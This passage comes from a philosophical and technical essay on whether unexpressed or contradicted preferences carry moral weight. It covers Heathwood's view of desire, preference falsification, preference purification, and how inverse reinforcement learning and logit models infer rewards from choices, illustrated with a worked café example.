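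A Weather Watcher wouldn't express anything even if its values changed. Functionalists can reply that a state with no role in guiding action is not a desire. Heathwood quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A Weather Watcher has no disposition to act, so on this definition it doesn't want sun, however much it enjoys sunny weather.

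Interpretivists reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They hold that a being has whatever beliefs and desires make the best sense of what it does. A Weather Watcher has no behaviour to make sense of, so interpreting it as hoping for sun is no better than interpreting it as hoping for rain. On this view, nothing makes it true that the Watcher wants one rather than the other.

A functionalist doesn't have to accept this, because a state can have a causal role without causing any movement. The Watcher's hope for sun makes it pay attention to gaps in the clouds and feel glad when one opens. A being that hoped for rain would feel differently about the same sky. Strawson thinks that a connection with feeling, but not with behaviour, is part of what a desire is.

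The philosopher Luke Roelofs argues instead that a motivating state needs only to be fit to motivate. If you never get the chance to act on a desire, you still have the desire, and a pain that you can do nothing about is still a pain. Roelofs uses "motivation" to mean something that happens from the subject's point of view, when a prospect seems attractive or an action seems called for, whether or not any movement follows. On this view, Weather Watchers who feel pleasure and displeasure have the kind of consciousness that matters morally.

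Roelofs's answer is more convincing if being "fit to motivate" depends on how things already seem to the Watcher, rather than on whether it would seek out sunshine if somebody gave it legs. What it would do with legs depends on how somebody connected them. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an artificial mind in which the signal from the emotional centre gets reversed on its way to the part that controls action. Judging by its behaviour, this mind prefers to suffer. The Center's essay gives most weight to what the mind feels, which seems right. If so, a disposition to act can suggest the exact opposite of what someone wants.

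Someone could still insist that "desire" refers only to states that guide action. Heathwood has a good response to such disputes. He would say that well-being depends on attraction, whatever we call it, even if the best theory of desire turned out to be about something else. A month of hail is bad for a Weather Watcher that finds hail agonising. Anyone who denies this has to explain why being unable to act makes the agony matter less, and the case of the paralysed woman makes that hard to do.

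### Behaviour without moral weight

A thermostat set to 22.5 degrees turns on the heating whenever the room gets colder. If we describe this as preferring 22.5 degrees, the thermostat expresses its preference all day. The Center on Long-Term Risk is willing to give this preference some extremely tiny weight, because people and animals resemble very complicated thermostats. But it suggests that thwarting ten million thermostats would probably be better than leaving one mouse to shiver for 30 seconds. The mouse counts for more in this comparison because of its feelings and the complexity of its mind, even though the thermostats may well show more behaviour.

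Heathwood goes further and argues that satisfying a merely behavioural desire, a disposition to pursue something that holds no attraction, does a person no good in itself. One of his cases is a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. At every moment that month he most wanted, in the behavioural sense, not to smoke, and he didn't smoke. If welfare depended on behavioural desires, he would have had an excellent month, but he would say it was miserable.

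In another case, Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, and forms a desire not to be eaten by one. She would pay more to avoid it than to get almost anything else she wants that day. If the strength of a desire depended on hypothetical choices like this one, she would gain enormously from forming this desire and having it satisfied. But she seems no better off than if the thought had never crossed her mind.

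Heathwood also considers a being with only behavioural desires, which plays chess to win but takes no pleasure in winning and doesn't mind losing. He compares it to IBM's computer Deep Blue and says that winning does it no good. Readers who disagree may be picturing Spock from *Star Trek*, but Spock has feelings and sometimes cries.

The cases of the smoker and Lois show that behaviour is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going. But a preference without attraction might still have moral weight. The woman in the café thinks salad is the better lunch, but nothing about salad appeals to her. On Heathwood's theory, getting salad would not benefit her in itself, though it might improve her health. He can add that people seldom value something without feeling anything about it, since someone who really cares about honesty tends to find lying repellent. Even so, a friend ordering for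 her might think he should respect her opinion because it is her life. If so, some preferences count for reasons other than their owner's well-being.

### Whether only conscious preferences count

Thermostats and Deep Blue are presumably not conscious, which may be the real reason their "preferences" carry little or no weight. Van der Deijl (2025) describes the underlying intuition that dogs and children have moral status while rocks, radios and Roombas do not. A widely cited explanation is that dogs and children are conscious. *Speciesism & Sentientism* makes the related point that some non-human beings clearly have interests, but nothing without consciousness clearly does.

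A consciousness requirement could apply to the preference or to the person who has it. Counting only preferences that someone is conscious of now would be too strict, because the woman's wish about her ashes would stop counting whenever she fell asleep. But counting every preference of a conscious person seems too generous. Suppose she always takes the left one of two identical cakes, has never noticed this, and would feel nothing either way if told. Swapping the cakes does her no harm. The most plausible version of the requirement counts preferences that are conscious or could become so.

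Philosophers also disagree about what kind of consciousness, if any, a being needs to matter morally. *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* (2024) distinguishes three positions. Valence sentientists think a being must have experiences that feel good or bad. Broad sentientists think it must be conscious but needn't have such experiences. Non-necessitarians think a being can matter without being conscious.

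Much of the argument is about imaginary beings called Vulcans, who are conscious but never feel pleasure, pain or attraction. Suppose a Vulcan has spent forty years on a mathematical proof that it judges worth finishing, and someone burns the manuscript for fun. Valence sentientists hold that this does not wrong the Vulcan. Many people find that hard to accept. However, Heathwood's warning about Spock applies here too, since it is difficult to imagine forty years of devotion without imagining some feeling.

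If the Vulcan does count, however, broad sentientists need to explain why. They could say that burning the proof is wrong because the Vulcan judged it worth finishing. But an unconscious duplicate that behaved identically would have something very like that judgement, so it is unclear what the Vulcan's consciousness adds. Roelofs takes a middle position, on which consciousness matters if it presents its subject with reasons for acting. The Vulcan's judgement would meet this condition, but the experience of a being that was only ever conscious of blue would not. Lee, in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, is more inclusive, and argues that a conscious subject should count as a subject of welfare even if its welfare could only ever be zero.

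Others appeal to agency. In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that a being that makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worth doing, and responds to reasons, can have moral standing because of this autonomy, even if it has no welfare. Such a being may still have to be conscious, because, as he points out, autonomy requires consciousness on some plausible views. Delon, in *Agential value*, argues more directly that things can go well or badly for a being that is not sentient. Similarly, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that artificial language agents could have well-being without being conscious. Veit, in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, replies that their view has stranger implications than the views they reject.

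The thermostat example is a good reason to think that consciousness matters, and the Vulcan example is a good reason to think that pleasure and pain are not all that matters. It is still hard to explain why consciousness would be necessary without appealing to feelings. But none of these positions gives a reason to require that a preference show in behaviour. The woman listening to the radio is conscious, feels irritated and has a considered view about what the nurse should do, so she counts morally under all of them.

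### Preferences that nobody could detect

The detectability requirement is much weaker than the other two, and it excludes no preferences if every preference depends on a state of the brain. It matters only if two patients could have exactly the same brain states and want opposite things.

People who think a preference must show in behaviour to count morally can give three reasons. A preference that nobody could detect can't guide anyone's decisions. If such preferences counted, people could invent them whenever it suited them, and nobody could prove them wrong. We also couldn't compare their strength with the strength of anyone else's preferences.

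The point about guidance is easiest to assess with numbers. Suppose the woman's doctor can either send her home or keep her in hospital, and all he knows is that she is equally likely to want either. If getting what she wants is worth 10 to her and not getting it is worth 0, each option has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Then her sister tells him that the woman always hated hospitals, which makes it 70% likely that she wants to go home. Sending her home now has an expected value of 7 and keeping her in hospital has an expected value of 3, so he should send her home.

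The sister's evidence changed what the doctor should do, but the weight of the woman's preference was 10 all along. The initial difference of 0 meant that his reasons on each side were balanced, not that he had none. Suppose he could also let her spend the weekends at home, a compromise worth 6 to her whichever she preferred. Before hearing from the sister, he should choose the compromise, because 6 is more than 5. Afterwards he should send her home, because 7 is more than 6. If a preference had no weight until someone detected it, he would have had no reason to choose the compromise or to ring the sister on the woman's behalf.

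A defender can object that the sister's evidence shows the preference was detectable. Suppose, then, that nothing could ever reveal which she wants. The doctor must treat either preference as equally likely, but he should still choose the compromise. He needs only some reason to think that she has a preference one way or the other, and most people do care where they live. If he had no reason to think so, her preference could not guide him. But, as with the ashes, her time in hospital might still go against what she wanted.

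Invented claims are a serious worry in practice. A hospital manager who needs the bed might announce that silent patients long to go home. The doctor can respond by asking for evidence, since an unsupported claim shouldn't change his probabilities. The problem is harder when people also invent the strength of a preference. Suppose someone says there is one chance in a thousand that the radio itself wants to stay on, with a strength of a million. The expected value of leaving it on would be 1,000, far more than the woman's 10. Someone else could just as easily say that the radio wants silence, and if the two claims are equally unsupported, they cancel out. But it isn't obvious that far-fetched claims always cancel exactly.

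This is a real difficulty for anyone who acts on expected value, but requiring preferences to be detectable doesn't remove it, because people can also invent preferences that are detectable in principle but that nobody can yet test for. A rule about proof is more useful. Courts acquit some guilty people because the evidence is too weak, but the acquittal doesn't make them innocent. Officials can likewise refuse to act on a wish when they have no evidence of it, while accepting that it may have mattered.

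The argument about comparing strengths would exclude too many preferences. If a preference had to be comparable in strength with other people's before it counted, many preferences that do show in behaviour wouldn't count either. For example, two customers' orders for the same cake don't show which of them wants it more.

It also matters who must be able to detect the preference. The woman knows that she hates the radio station. If her own awareness is enough, every conscious preference meets the requirement, so the requirement adds nothing to the condition about consciousness. If other people must be able to detect it, a preference she is painfully aware of could lose its weight because of a limit on what they can know. The stroke made her preference harder for them to discover, but that was no reason to give it less weight. It is difficult to see why the preference should lose all its weight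 if discovering it became impossible.

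## When a person may be credited with preferences her choices contradict

If a preference can count without showing in behaviour, somebody has to decide which hidden preferences people have. A nurse who guesses that a paralysed patient hates the radio contradicts nothing the patient has done. Bringing salad to a woman who has ordered cake every day this month, on the grounds that she really wants salad, is a bigger step. It is sometimes justified, because people sometimes choose against their own preferences. But anyone with power over her could override her choices on the same grounds whenever they were inconvenient to him.

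### Pressure, resignation and mistakes

People often hide what they want because others would punish them for wanting it. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and distinguishes the private preference a person holds from the public one she displays. In *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), he gives the example of someone who joins a riot against the government. The rioter has revealed that he would rather riot than not, which is trivially true of anyone who riots. But he may have joined only because staying out looked dangerous, without wanting a change of government.

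The woman's remarks about salad could be a case of the same thing, if her friends would tease her for admitting that she loves cake. Or perhaps her friends love cake too, and praise salad only because each of them thinks the others mean it. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance, and *Modelling conditionally respected social norms* argues that researchers have paid too little attention to how it differs from preference falsification. Friends who are only mistaken about one another may all order cake once they learn the truth, but that knowledge won't help someone whose friends really do disapprove.

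Other people stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after Aesop's fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster analysed such adaptive preferences as changes that happen without a person's awareness, unlike a deliberate effort to want less. Amartya Sen argued that very deprived people often learn to be content with little, so their desires are a poor measure of how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural India who expressed no anger about lacking clean water until a government programme encouraged them to see it as something they were owed.

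Someone whose preferences have adapted isn't hiding anything. Suppose the woman had grown up in a house where only her brothers got cake, and sincerely said that she had never cared for it. An observer who credited her with a secret craving would be wrong, however unfair her childhood was. He could say that she would have liked cake if her parents had offered it, or that they should have offered it, but neither claim is about what she wants now. Some adaptation is also sensible, as when a man too old to become a dancer takes up gardening and loves it.

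People also make mistakes and give in to temptation, and it can be hard to know which of their choices was the mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. The median was $7.12 among students who were given the mug first and could then sell it back. Everyone would go home with either a mug or some money, so the difference looks irrational, but the results don't show whether $7.12 was too high or $3.12 too low.

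In another experiment, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. Today's hunger is a strange reason for choosing next week's snack, but that doesn't show that the healthy choice was the right one.

Some mistakes are easier to identify. Energy companies often sell the same product on different tariffs, and when the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can safely say that those customers wanted to pay less.

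### What a better-informed self would choose

The economist John Harsanyi drew a well-known distinction between a person's manifest and true preferences. Her manifest preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a good state of mind for making decisions. Harsanyi thought that only true preferences should count in deciding what ought to be done, and he also excluded antisocial ones, such as those arising from sadism or envy.

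A case from Kreitner's *Anti-preferences* shows why this idea is appealing. A diner orders chicken, but the waiter brings steak by mistake, and it turns out to be the best meal she has had in years. Her manifest preference was for chicken, so by that standard the mistake made her worse off. But she would have ordered the steak if she had known how much she would enjoy it, so she got what she truly preferred.

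Harsanyi's definition is harder to apply when there are several ways to improve someone's thinking. As the Center on Long-Term Risk admits, different procedures for idealising a person's preferences may lead to very different results. If the woman spent a week reading about heart disease, she might order salad. After another week with a friend who regretted a lifetime of dieting, she might go back to cake. Both weeks would leave her better informed, and her preference might depend on which came last.

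It is also unclear why she should care what her idealised self would choose. Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that a perfectly rational version of someone might have quite different interests, so satisfying that version's preferences could leave the actual person indifferent or even upset her.

### Discarding choices or correcting them

Welfare economists have developed two main methods they can apply to real choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2009) stay close to what people actually choose. They describe each choice by the objects on offer and by its "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to what is good for the person. As Infante and colleagues explain, the analyst ranks one object above another only if the person's choice between them stays the same whatever the conditions. If this leaves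 too much undecided, he can discard "suspect" choices, which are those she made when something impaired her ability to pay attention, process information or do what she wanted.

Suppose the woman picks cake when the café puts cake at the front of the counter, and salad when salad is at the front. The position of the food is an ancillary condition, so these orders give no ranking. If the analyst learns that she was always on the phone when she picked cake, he can discard those orders, and the remaining ones rank salad above cake. If she was also on the phone when she picked salad, he has no orders left to use and should not rank the two foods.

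This method is cautious because it credits her only with preferences that she has acted on in some conditions. But the analyst still has to make judgements that he can't base on her choices alone. For example, if the café puts the freshest food at the front and she cares about freshness, position is a good reason for her choice. He also needs some idea of what she wanted to do before he can tell whether something stopped her from doing it.

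The other method reconstructs what she would have chosen without error. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised it in their book *Nudge*, want to make people better off by their own standards. They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Economists often call the preferences of this error-free chooser "latent", meaning that error conceals them, not just that she hasn't yet had a chance to express them. Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call the attempt to recover these preferences "preference purification".

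Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a numerical method for cases such as a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. They fit a psychological model to her answers that allows for two biases, misjudging probabilities and giving losses extra weight. They then remove both biases from the model, and the doctor chooses the treatment it ranks highest.

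Suppose an operation is equally likely to add three years to her life or take two away, and she said in the survey that she would refuse it. If she counts losses double, the operation's value to her is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 × 2 = −0.5. Without the extra weight on losses, its value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, which reverses her answer and implies that the doctor should operate. The correction is an improvement only if she gave losses extra weight by mistake. She may instead have thought that the harm of losing two years outweighs the benefit of gaining three.

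### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object that purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, and the shell distorts them before the person acts on them. Psychology offers no evidence for such an agent. Some psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but reflective thinking evolved later and seems to support the automatic kind. We have no reason to assume it could produce complete and consistent preferences on its own.

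The objection rests on a thought experiment as well as on psychology. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but his reasons may not settle which matters more. He also feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and he could act on it without making an error in reasoning. So even someone who makes no errors might choose differently when the café rearranges the counter. SuperReasoner could adopt a fixed preference, but he would have to make it up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

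Defenders of purification reply that they don't need an inner agent. In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the psychological objection. He also questions the objections that there is little evidence for purified preferences and that policies should aim to help people choose, not to satisfy those preferences. In his version of the example, Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. That seems enough to conclude he would rather have fruit.

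Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe may also care about small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted the fruit. His regrets show that he weighs his concerns differently at different times, but not which weighing is correct. Asking Joe which is his true self doesn't help either, because his answer may depend on whether he is hungry.

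*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a more promising reply by distinguishing two ideas of rationality. On the procedural idea, a preference is rational if correct reasoning produced it, so purification does seem to need an inner reasoner. On the structural idea, a person is rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came by them. We can then define her purified preferences as those of a version of her whose attitudes fit together but otherwise differ as little as possible from her own.

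This definition doesn't assume an inner agent, but it doesn't always give a single answer. The woman's attitudes would fit together better if she stopped wanting to order cake or if she stopped thinking salad was the better lunch, and it isn't obvious which is the smaller change.

Sunstein's view is simpler. In an exchange that Collins reproduces in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, he calls it "psychologically fine" to think that people have prior preferences that bias or missing information stops them from satisfying. He is right about the energy customers, and Infante and colleagues accept cases like that one, because the cheapest tariff for the same product doesn't depend on the customer's mood. Their objection succeeds against the assumption that people always have a consistent preference, even about how to balance health against pleasure, which is a large part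 of what the woman in the café has to decide.

### Whether the dispute mixes two senses of "preference"

Fanciullo thinks both methods fail to distinguish two senses of "preference", which match Heathwood's two kinds of desire. In Hausman's example, Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she has promised her husband to stay sober. Fanciullo calls wine her genuine preference and water her behavioural preference.

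By definition, people always choose what they behaviourally prefer. But according to Fanciullo, satisfying their genuine preferences is what makes them better off. Economists who measure welfare by choices need one sense of "preference" that is closely tied to both choice and welfare, and neither of these senses is. Correcting errors in people's choices doesn't solve the problem, because a perfectly rational person might still choose to suffer some harm in another person's place.

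This explains why each method can seem obviously right and then go wrong. Fanciullo recognises that it doesn't give economists a better measure, since choices are weak evidence of genuine preferences and people are often mistaken about their own feelings. He tentatively suggests that economists look instead at people's opportunities to get what attracts them, such as access to work, health care and hobbies.

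His distinction also doesn't quite fit the woman in the café, because her genuine and behavioural preferences are both for cake. Anyone who orders salad for her must therefore appeal to her judgement about lunch, or to her health, rather than to a hidden genuine preference for salad.

### Overruling people in their own name

A parent can ration a two-year-old's chocolate without pretending that the child secretly wants less. People who overrule an adult often claim that she secretly wants what they have chosen, because this lets them present their decision as hers. The claim is hard to refute, since they can blame her protests on the same confusion as her choice. A government facing riots, for example, could cite Kuran and claim that the crowds are rioting only because they fear one another.

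Brian Tomasik takes this worry further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's essay. He compares a decision to an election among the neurons in a person's brain, and thinks the losing side may deserve some weight too. Suppose your neurons would, on the whole, accept a kick in the knee for a trip to an amusement park, but you refuse to be kicked. Tomasik's intuition is that nobody should force you, though he feels sorry for the neurons that miss the rides. If you wanted the deal but your neurons would dislike the kick more than they would enjoy the rides, he would be more inclined to stop you.

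He calls the general danger "neural authoritarianism" and gives two reasons for caution. Anyone who second-guesses your introspection may be less accurate than you. Even if they were more accurate, you might resent their control, and corrupt leaders could exploit that power. Both are good reasons, but they concern the consequences of overruling people. A woman might also object to a kind and accurate expert choosing her lunch because the choice is hers to make.

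Milder interventions raise a similar problem. Sunstein and Thaler argue that some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. Hausman and Welch, whose argument Infante and colleagues discuss, reply that how the influence works still matters. A manager who gives customers facts about nutrition leaves them in control of their decision. If she puts the salad at the front because she knows they aren't paying attention, she takes away some of that control, even though they can still buy cake.

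### Three tests for an ascription

Suppose the designers of the lunch machine think the woman prefers salad, even though she orders other food. They could test whether this claim predicts what she does when her information or the pressure on her changes, whether she agrees with the claim when they tell her, and whether she can reject it.

A claim about what someone really wants should imply something about what she would do in other circumstances. If the rioter joined only out of fear, he should stay at home once it is safe. If an energy customer wants to save money, she should switch when a neighbour shows her a cheaper tariff. If someone insists that the woman wants salad but expects her to order cake whatever happens, nobody can check the claim.

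The designers could let her order the night before, when she isn't hungry. If she picks salad, she may have a preference for salad that hunger overrides at the counter, or she may want salad in the evening and cake at lunchtime. Both explanations fit equally well, and more orders won't show which is right, because behaviour alone can't separate errors from preferences. She may also be wrong about what she will want the next day. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction* describes someone who wants apples today and expects to want them tomorrow, but will want oranges.

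Changing the pressure on a person can also change what she wants. *Conditional meta-preferences* describes someone who would want to keep believing a claim despite strong evidence against it, but would want to drop it if most of her social group did. So if the woman switched to salad after making new friends, either her old friends had been suppressing a preference for it or her new ones had created one. For a patient who can't respond at all, the designers would have no behaviour to predict.

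Asking her whether she agrees can help, because people sometimes accept corrections to their preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. If u is the value of a prize and winning nothing is worth 0, his first preference implies that 0.11 × u($500,000) is greater than 0.1 × u($2.5 million), and his second implies the opposite. Savage then imagined each gamble as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. He saw that, within each pair, the two gambles differed only on tickets 1 to 11, and he reversed his second preference.

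He still felt drawn to his original answers, though, and his theory of rational choice required him to revise them. A theory about healthy eating might similarly lead the woman to agree that she prefers salad. She might also agree to please the designers, or because their question gave her the idea. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* suggests that a questioner may get only one or two answers before the questions change the attitude they are about. Adaptive preferences cause a different problem. Someone who has stopped wanting what she can't have will sincerely and accurately deny that she wants it, but that doesn't make her situation fair.

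The ability to reject an ascribed preference is more useful as protection than as evidence of what a person wants. If the machine sends salad and the woman can easily swap it for cake, a wrong guess does her little harm. But she may eat the salad just because she didn't bother to send it back. Refusal isn't conclusive either, since a person with an addiction may refuse help during a craving she wishes she didn't have. And the woman can't reject a preference if she doesn't know it has been ascribed to her, as might happen if the machine quietly stopped offering cake.

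The designers could avoid most of these problems by having the machine follow the woman's instructions. If she regularly picks salad the night before, says she would like help sticking to it, and can still get cake at the counter, the machine can order salad for her without anyone having to claim that she never really wanted the cake.

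## How preferences are calculated from choices, and how a wrong model of the person distorts them

Often the designers of the lunch machine will have no instructions from the woman, only a list of her past orders, and they will need a method for working out what she wants from it. Economists have developed one called "dynamic discrete choice", and computer scientists have developed one called "inverse reinforcement learning". According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), the two fields started independently and converged on similar mathematics.

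In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A program then learns, by trial and error, a policy (a rule for acting) that collects as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes someone's policy and looks for a reward function that could have produced it. Engineers who only want a robot to imitate an expert driver can accept any reward function that leads to good driving. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) mainly concerns a more demanding use, in which the reward function has to describe what the person really wants, as it must for the lunch machine.

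### From ten orders to an estimate

Say the woman ordered cake on eight days out of ten and salad on the other two. To infer her wants from these orders, the program needs a model of choice, which gives how likely she is to order each dish, given what she wants. The simplest model is that people always choose what they want most. On that model, she must value cake and salad exactly equally, since otherwise she would have ordered the same dish every day.

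Many programs instead assume Boltzmann-rational choice, on which people choose better options more often but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and the sum covers every available action b. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a, including the value of whatever follows from it. For a single lunch with no later consequences, Q(s, a) is the value of the dish. β measures how closely choices follow value. If β is 0, she picks at random, and if β is very large, she almost always picks the best dish.

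With β set to 1, the program can calculate how probable her orders are under any candidate reward function. It then applies Bayes' rule, which multiplies each candidate's initial probability by the probability of the orders under that candidate, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The table shows this calculation for three candidates that start out equally probable.

| Candidate | Predicted share of cake | Probability of these ten orders | Probability afterwards |
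|---|---|---|---|
| Cake is worth 1.39 more | 80% | 0.8⁸ × 0.2² = 0.0067 | 87% |
| They are worth the same | 50% | 0.5¹⁰ = 0.0010 | 13% |
| Salad is worth 1.39 more | 20% | 0.2⁸ × 0.8² = 0.0000016 | 0.02% |

The program can report the most probable candidate, or average all three to get a difference of 1.21 in favour of cake. If it searches every possible difference for the best fit, it gets ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39.

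More orders would make the program's conclusion more certain. If she ordered cake on 80 days out of 100, the first candidate would fit her orders over 200 million times better than the second. But the extra orders wouldn't test the model of choice, because with two dishes and one setting, the program could match any proportion of cake orders by adjusting the difference in value between the dishes.

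Rawat and Rust describe a project that used the method to infer travellers' preferences about traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery from 110 million Google Maps trips. The reward function had 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%.

### Why she sometimes orders salad

Economists call the Boltzmann formula the logit model, which Daniel McFadden applied to people's choices in the 1970s. Developers of language models use it too, with answers in place of the café's dishes. They commonly show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and assume that the probability of preferring the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two answers.

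These fields explain the randomness differently. Economists assume that the woman always orders what she wants most that day, but that the analyst can't see all of her reasons. Perhaps the cake looked dry on the two days she had salad. If these hidden reasons follow a particular probability distribution, her choices follow the formula exactly. Computer scientists often assume instead that she gets a bonus for being unpredictable, measured by the entropy of her choices. When the model covers a sequence of choices, they call it maximal causal entropy.

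In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the two versions predict exactly the same behaviour if the hidden reasons and the bonus have matching sizes, so no one could use a record of choices to tell them apart. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about unpredictability for its own sake. They mention another derivation, by Matějka and McKay, in which it takes effort for people to learn about their options before choosing. Another possibility is that the woman makes mistakes.

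A machine that sends her cake every day will give her the wrong lunch about two days in ten if she had hidden reasons for ordering salad, but it will improve on her own choices if the salads were mistakes.

### Adding temptation to the model

Now imagine that the café keeps its cakes in a brightly lit case beside the till. The designers think the display adds 2 to the pull of the cake, and that this extra pull is no part of what she wants. Her orders then reflect the real difference in value plus the temptation:

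1.39 = (value of cake − value of salad) + 2

The real difference is −0.61, so she prefers salad. The models with and without temptation both predict that she will order cake 80% of the time, so her receipts can't distinguish between them. The conclusion also depends on the size of the temptation. If it were 1 rather than 2, she would prefer cake by 0.39.

The designers could test the models by asking her to order a day ahead, when she can't see the display. If the model without temptation is right, she should still order cake 80% of the time. If the temptation model is right, she should order salad with probability exp(0.61) / (1 + exp(0.61)), or about 65%. If she ordered ten lunches this way and picked salad for six of them, that result would be about 43 times as probable under the temptation model as under the other. Designers who had thought the two models equally likely would then be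 about 98% confident that the display was tempting her.

This shows a preference for salad only if the choice she makes ahead of time reveals what she really wants. In a third model, cake really is worth 1.39 more to her, but ordering ahead adds 2 to the pull of salad because she likes to think of herself as a healthy eater. Like the temptation model, this model predicts that she will choose cake 80% of the time at the counter and salad 65% of the time the day before. Armstrong and Mindermann proved an impossibility theorem about the general problem of choosing between such models.

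### What the right model leaves open

Even designers who knew exactly how the woman chooses could not fully work out her reward function, because her orders at the counter determine only β multiplied by the difference in value between the dishes. A difference of 1.39 with β = 1 fits her orders as well as a difference of 13.9 with β = 0.1. If the designers knew β, they could calculate the difference, but they usually have to assume it. A wrong β doesn't change which dish they infer she prefers, but it does change how strong they infer the preference to be, which matters to a preference utilitarian weighing her wish for cake against someone else's.

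The other gap is harder to notice. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation, and change the reward function as follows:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives now to a reward one step later, and E[Φ(s′)] is the expected potential of the next situation. This change, which computer scientists call reward shaping, adds the discounted expected potential of the next situation and subtracts the potential of the current one. The potential added at each step cancels the potential subtracted at the next, so the total value of every action available in situation s falls by the same amount, Φ(s). The differences between actions stay the same, so the person's choices do too. Kang also sets out the converse, that if two reward functions of this form lead to the same choices, with the discount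 factor and the consequences of actions held fixed, they must differ by a potential.

For example, suppose the woman either walks straight to the office on weekday mornings or stops at the café on the way. Her discount factor is 0.9. Here are two reward functions for her. The second comes from giving the café a potential of 10 and everywhere else a potential of 0.

| | Home to office | Home to café | Café to office |
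|---|---|---|---|
| Mild liking for the café | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Love of the café, dread of leaving it | 0 | 10 | −10 |

On the first, stopping at the café is worth 1. On the second, it is worth 10 − 0.9 × 10, which is also 1. As long as the machine only has to predict her weekday mornings, it can use either.

On Saturday, when she doesn't have to go to the office, the machine can book her a table at the café or a swim, which is known to be worth 5 to her. If she mildly likes the café, it should book the swim. If she loves the café and dreads leaving it for work, the table is now worth 10, so it should book that. Even years of weekday records would not help distinguish these cases. Skalse and Abate show that this problem affects all the standard models of choice. Even a program with the correct model is guaranteed to find the best policy only if the change is in where the person starts, not in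 the consequences of actions or the discount factor.

The usual reason to infer preferences is to deal with new settings, since a machine that only had to repeat the woman's weekdays could copy them. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues inferred what Danish car owners wanted and used this to simulate other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. Someone forecasting the effects of a first tax on cake would also have to infer preferences from choices made without it. Some predictions about new settings are the same for every reward function that fits the data, so economists don't always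 have to find the right one.

They often deal with shaping by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every situation. Kang says that this is only a normalisation, which doesn't restrict the preferences a model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous". The café example shows why they disagree. If the designers set the reward for walking to the office at 0, both from home and from the café, they get the first row of the table, which describes her weekdays perfectly well. But if she dreads leaving the café, the 0 is wrong, and the machine will book the wrong thing on Saturday. So the anchor is harmless for describing what she already does but can mislead the designers about what she wants. It is easier to defend in Rust's own study of when to replace bus engines, where the anchor was replacing the engine, because an engine has a price.

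A better solution is to watch people in more than one setting. Cao and colleagues proved that observing someone in two environments is enough to identify their rewards, apart from a constant, if the consequences of actions differ enough between the two. The designers might therefore learn more from watching someone on a few Saturdays than from another year of weekdays.

Others have tried to learn the potential from the data. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, one program imitates an expert while another tries to tell the imitation from the expert's behaviour, using a score made up of a reward and a potential. Kang shows that this finds the true reward only under strict conditions. Among other things, the reward must depend on the situation and not the action, and each action in a given situation must always have the same outcome. If the woman dreads the walk to work itself, her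 reward depends on an action, and the first condition fails.

### Which errors about the person do little harm

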